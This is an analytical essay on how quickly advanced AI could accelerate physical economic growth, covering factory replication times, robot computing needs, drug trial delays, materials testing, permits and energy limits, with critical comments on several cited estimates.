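If thinking became abundant, the rest of the economy could run short of other inputs, just as an AI laboratory can run short of chips for experiments. A million extra engineers would still need cement, machines and manual workers to build a factory. They could not make cells grow faster, and they might have to wait years for a building permit.

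### Replication time

Replication time is how long a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots takes to produce a second, equal set. It matters little today, because a second set would have nobody to run it. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and AI could do all the work, the second set would come with its own workforce, and the two sets could build two more.

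Suppose that each new set starts work only when it is complete, nothing wears out and people consume nothing:

| | One-year replication time | Five-year replication time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 100% | 15% |
| Sets after 5 years | 32 | 2 |
| Sets after 10 years | 1,024 | 4 |
| Sets after 20 years | About 1 million | 16 |

More AI engineers would not help the slower economy unless they found a quicker way to build. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year means doubling every 2.6 years, which physical output could not do with a five-year replication time. If people consumed half of the output, physical capital would take twice as long to double, so explosive growth would require a replication time below 1.3 years.

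### An estimate from American industry

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates replication time from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other official tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

In an economy with a single product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

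g = (1 − a)/k − d

where a is the share of output that production itself uses up, k is the capital needed to produce one unit a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.08, g is 0.75 a year, and the economy doubles in 11 months. These values are only an illustration. With hundreds of industries, the calculation looks for the mix in which every kind of capital can grow at the same, fastest rate. This method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, and the resulting mix contains far more machinery and metal production than today's economy does.

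*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, puts the economy's maximum growth rate at 0.788 a year, which would double its size in ten and a half months. He assumes that technology stays the same and that factories run as intensively as they could in an emergency. In his model, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much, AI needed ten times the computing power and factories kept today's hours, the economy would double in just over two years.

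Construction delays slow this down. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders buy materials as they go, so the average piece of capital sits idle for about half the construction time. A rough way to allow for this is

g = 0.8 × e^(−gL)

where L is the average wait in years. With no wait, the economy doubles in about 10 months. A wait of three months raises this to 12 months, a year raises it to 17, and two years to 22.

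Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that Binder's growth rate falls by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that if today's solar panels replaced fossil fuels, the electricity industry would need 1.6 years to reproduce itself, far longer than the other industries compared. This switch would raise the doubling time for the whole economy from seven months to 17.

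Binder notes that other estimates agree with his, including Hanson's and a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Karnofsky started the project behind Binder's series and Davidson commented on it.

Readers of the first post raised doubts about chips, and one thought manufacturers would struggle to double their output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that firms could compensate for long lead times by expanding chip production further. But he conceded that his tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a weakness of the method because the tables count dollars, and a dollar's worth of ordinary machine tools can't replace a dollar's worth of the machines that print the finest circuits. A new factory for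 the most advanced chips also takes four to five years from planning to use.

A reader who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Binder and Moorhouse, 2026) comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the main figure is for an economy that has already automated everything and is devoted to growth.

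### Building the first robots

Today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder therefore models the transition separately, using 71 industries. In this model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

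In the short run, he expects physical goods to become more expensive, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also expect the first phase to rely on human workers directed by AI. Robots that can build more robots would come next, followed by machines that assemble products atom by atom.

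Robot bodies are already fairly cheap. The robot maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. The best control systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much easier than rewiring a house. Binder argues that the hardware is good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and more recently to perform surgery. These examples show that a machine can do skilled work under a person's control, but not that AI can control it as well or that it would last in a muddy trench.

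Demand could also limit growth. A commenter on Binder's first post asks who would buy a car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in a little over three years. After that, growth would depend on new wants, or on governments and companies that kept building to stay ahead of their rivals, and another commenter points out that an arms race has no natural limit.

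### Whether physical work needs far more computing power

Controlling robots also takes computing power. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that this requirement could keep people in physical jobs long after computers have taken over mental work. He assumes a computer needs 10^14 operations to replace an hour of mental work and 10^21 to replace an hour of physical work, ten million times as many. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year, growing by about 22 percent annually. At that rate, capacity would take 92 years to grow enough to replace a billion hours of physical work a year.

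The 92-year wait appears to rest on a unit error. Earlier in the paper, Bara puts the capacity of the world's AI chips at 10^22 operations per second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the yearly figure should be about 3 × 10^29. With that correction, the wait is about six years.

A billion hours is also a year's work for only about 500,000 full-time employees. If all of the world's 3.5 billion workers did physical work, replacing them would take 50 years with computing power growing by 22 percent a year, or about eight years at the recent pace of 3.3-fold growth a year.

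Bara's gap between the computing needs of mental and physical work is also doubtful. For robots' computing needs, he cites Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024), which gives no such figures. It estimates that the whole brain, which controls the body as well as thinking, performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Bara's figure for physical work comes to 2.8 × 10^17 a second, at least 28 times that estimate. His figure for mental work is probably too low. A person thinks at a rate of about 30,000 tokens an hour. At 10^11 operations per token, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, that makes 3 × 10^15 operations an hour, 30 times his figure.

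Erdil thinks robots lag because of their algorithms. Evolution had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract reasoning, so the brain's methods for them are much harder to match. He expects the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to resist automation for longer than research or programming. Data that Epoch AI collected up to mid-2025 fit this view. The largest models for handling objects were typically trained with about 1 percent of the computing power used for leading models in other fields, so developers could have used much more if computing power were the main obstacle.

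AI researchers might therefore remove this limit themselves by finding better methods, though they would need real robots to test them on. If some physical task could never be automated, output would still grow in Bara's model, and it would grow half as fast as computing power if mental and physical work were weighted equally. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity were below 1, the task would eventually stop growth.

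### Drug development, stage by stage

Some experiments are slow because they study slow processes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and the first clinical trials. Trials and approval typically take another eight years.

AI workers could help at every stage, but some waits would remain:

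| Stage | What AI workers could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Reading papers, predicting protein structures, proposing causes of disease | Growing cells and animals to test whether the target matters |
| Designing a drug | Predicting which molecules bind to the target or are toxic | Making the molecules and checking the predictions |
| Trials for safety | Planning, recruitment and data analysis | Waiting for side effects to appear |
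| Trials for benefit | Choosing suitable patients, testing several doses at once | Waiting for the disease to respond |
| Approval | Writing and checking the application | Any review period the law requires |

The early stages take most of the time, and they are where AI can help most. Epoch AI quotes a malaria researcher who had struggled for years with a problem until AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, helped his team see how the parts fitted together. If AI cut the 28 years of early work to a tenth and left the trials unchanged, the total would fall from 36 years to just under 11. Making the remaining laboratory work instant would save less than three more years.

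Larger trials can save some of the remaining eight years. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 200 heart attacks, and 2 percent of patients have one each year. This takes a year with 10,000 patients and three months with 40,000. But if the drug protects people only after two years of use, a three-month trial won't show the benefit, however many patients it has. A larger trial also needs more volunteers, nurses and hospital visits, which AI workers can't supply by copying themselves.

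Better predictions could make each trial more useful. About half of the drug candidates that enter each of the three trial phases fail, so one in eight passes all three. If AI reduced the failure rate in each phase to a quarter, 42 percent would pass, more than three times as many. Patients would get more new drugs, though each one would still spend years in trials.

Early evidence on AI-designed drugs is a poor guide to how newer AI systems will affect drug development. Epoch AI mentions studies suggesting that drugs developed with the help of AI may have higher approval rates than average, but does not consider the studies very relevant because they count older methods as AI. It also expects the drugs approved in 2030 to be ones already in trials in 2025, so any help from AI in designing them would have come from earlier systems.

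A fixed delay limits how fast researchers learn, but not how many drugs can arrive each year. If ten times as many drugs entered trials every year from now on, ten times as many could reach patients each year, starting eight years from now. But researchers who need the results of one trial to design the next drug would still wait eight years for each round. Three rounds would take 24 years, while Amodei hopes AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Simulations could replace some rounds, but they need accurate biological data, which are scarce outside a few areas such as genetic sequences and protein structures.

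### Tests of materials and machines

Engineers have more ways to speed up a test than doctors do. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10-degree Celsius rise in temperature. By that rule, a material kept 60 degrees hotter than usual ages 64 times as fast, so 25 years of ageing takes less than five months. The test can mislead if the heat causes damage that would never occur in normal use.

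Engineers can also change the product so that it needs less testing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs solar panels to last one year instead of the usual 25, because an economy that doubles every few months would soon outgrow them. Testing such a panel over its whole lifespan takes a year.

Nobody knows how much testing more exotic technologies would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but have barely tried to estimate how difficult particular inventions are. It identifies only one public attempt that makes explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on energy. Its historical examples show that theory can come long before practice. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, and the first rocket reached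 space 41 years later. Faster thinkers might have closed much of that gap, but they would still have had to build engines and test them through repeated failures.

### Permits, liability and habits

A working product still needs permission and customers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the steps in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Research also depends on feedback from real use, so a laboratory can't complete all the steps quickly by itself.

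Factory electrification is the classic example of slow organisational change. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building, which took decades.

In a more recent case, from medicine, Geoffrey Hinton said around 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than when he made it. Heavy use of AI therefore need not reduce employment, but these models do only parts of a radiologist's job. A hospital might employ fewer radiologists if it could buy a system that did the whole job.

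Liability can keep people in a job even when AI can do most of the work. Suppose AI writes a hospital's scan reports, but a doctor must check and sign each one because someone has to answer for mistakes. If checking a report takes a fifth as long as writing one, each doctor can handle five times as many scans as before, however fast the AI runs.

Permits can either delay factory construction or cap it. Suppose a factory needs three years for its permit and one year for construction. Robots that build it in three months shorten the project from four years to three and a quarter. If the permit office can handle any number of applications, companies can apply years ahead, and after the first wait factories can open as fast as robots build them. If the office approves only ten factories a year, faster construction can't raise that limit. Binder's tables include what American factories spent on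 following the rules of 2017, but not the factories that never got a permit.

The economist Eli Dourado applies this reasoning to some of the largest parts of the economy, including housing, energy and health care, and argues that better technology alone will not make them much more productive. An AI architect can design a block of flats in a minute, but a builder still can't put it up where zoning rules forbid it. If productivity in large sectors didn't grow, they would become weak links that limit growth in the rest of the economy.

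### The pressure to change the rules

Binder accepts that regulation and slow adoption would cause delays but doubts they could stop an industrial explosion. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled employees joining a firm than like cars or railways, because customers would not have to redesign everything around them. He also points out that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

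He calls a few years of adoption a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This does not answer Narayanan, who expects adoption to take decades. Uncertainty about when a change will start is also no evidence of how long it will take.

The argument from competition is stronger. If one American state bans robots, factories can open in a neighbouring one. If the United States holds back and China does not, China gains a much larger industrial base. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in industrial growth, which could let a country that lost the race to build advanced AI still overtake its rivals in industry.

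Governments can change rules quickly when they see an emergency. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally run in sequence and built up production before they had results, while governments carried much of the financial risk. The trials were also quick because so many people were catching the disease, an advantage that trials of a drug for a slow illness would not have. Governments can tighten rules just as fast. According to Binder, the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

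But competition does not always loosen rules. Many expensive cities have kept strict limits on building for decades, although they lose residents and businesses to cheaper places. Homeowners there benefit from the limits and can vote to keep them. Workers who expect robots to replace them would have a similar reason to defend restrictions, and in a democracy they could be a majority. Competition between countries may be harder to resist than competition between cities, because a country that falls behind also risks its security.

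### Ceilings, delays and limits AI workers could relax

Energy and land limit how large the economy can grow, and replication time determines how soon it reaches that limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 333 times the 18 terawatts people use today. Growing that much takes a little over eight doublings, or about eight years with a one-year replication time and 42 years with a five-year one. Materials could run short earlier. Today's copper reserves would be enough for about 1,100 terawatts, although higher prices would lead miners to open new deposits and engineers to use aluminium instead. People would also want to keep most of the land for other purposes, so the practical limit is lower, but still many times today's output.

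Work that only people can do, or that the law reserves for them, also limits production. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more human workers, provided everyone could learn that task. AI workers could raise this limit by preparing the work so that each person could do more of it. Removing the limit would take better AI in some cases and a new law in others.

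Construction times, clinical trials and the slow spread of new methods mostly delay output. They also lower the growth rate when each round of progress has to wait for the one before, as in drug research. A ban in one country also mainly delays world output, because production can move elsewhere. Only a lasting ban across all the major economies would cap it.

AI workers have the most influence over how quickly industry can copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lists several ways to speed this up without new science, such as bringing average factories up to the standard of the best, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and leaving out everything that exists only for human staff. Part 4 describes a minimal solar power system that would repay the energy used to build it in about ten days and could double in 16, even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long and time allowed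 for building the factories. The design relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and it covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be harder to speed up. Clinical trials would be harder still, so even an economy that doubled its solar power every month could wait years to learn whether a new drug works.
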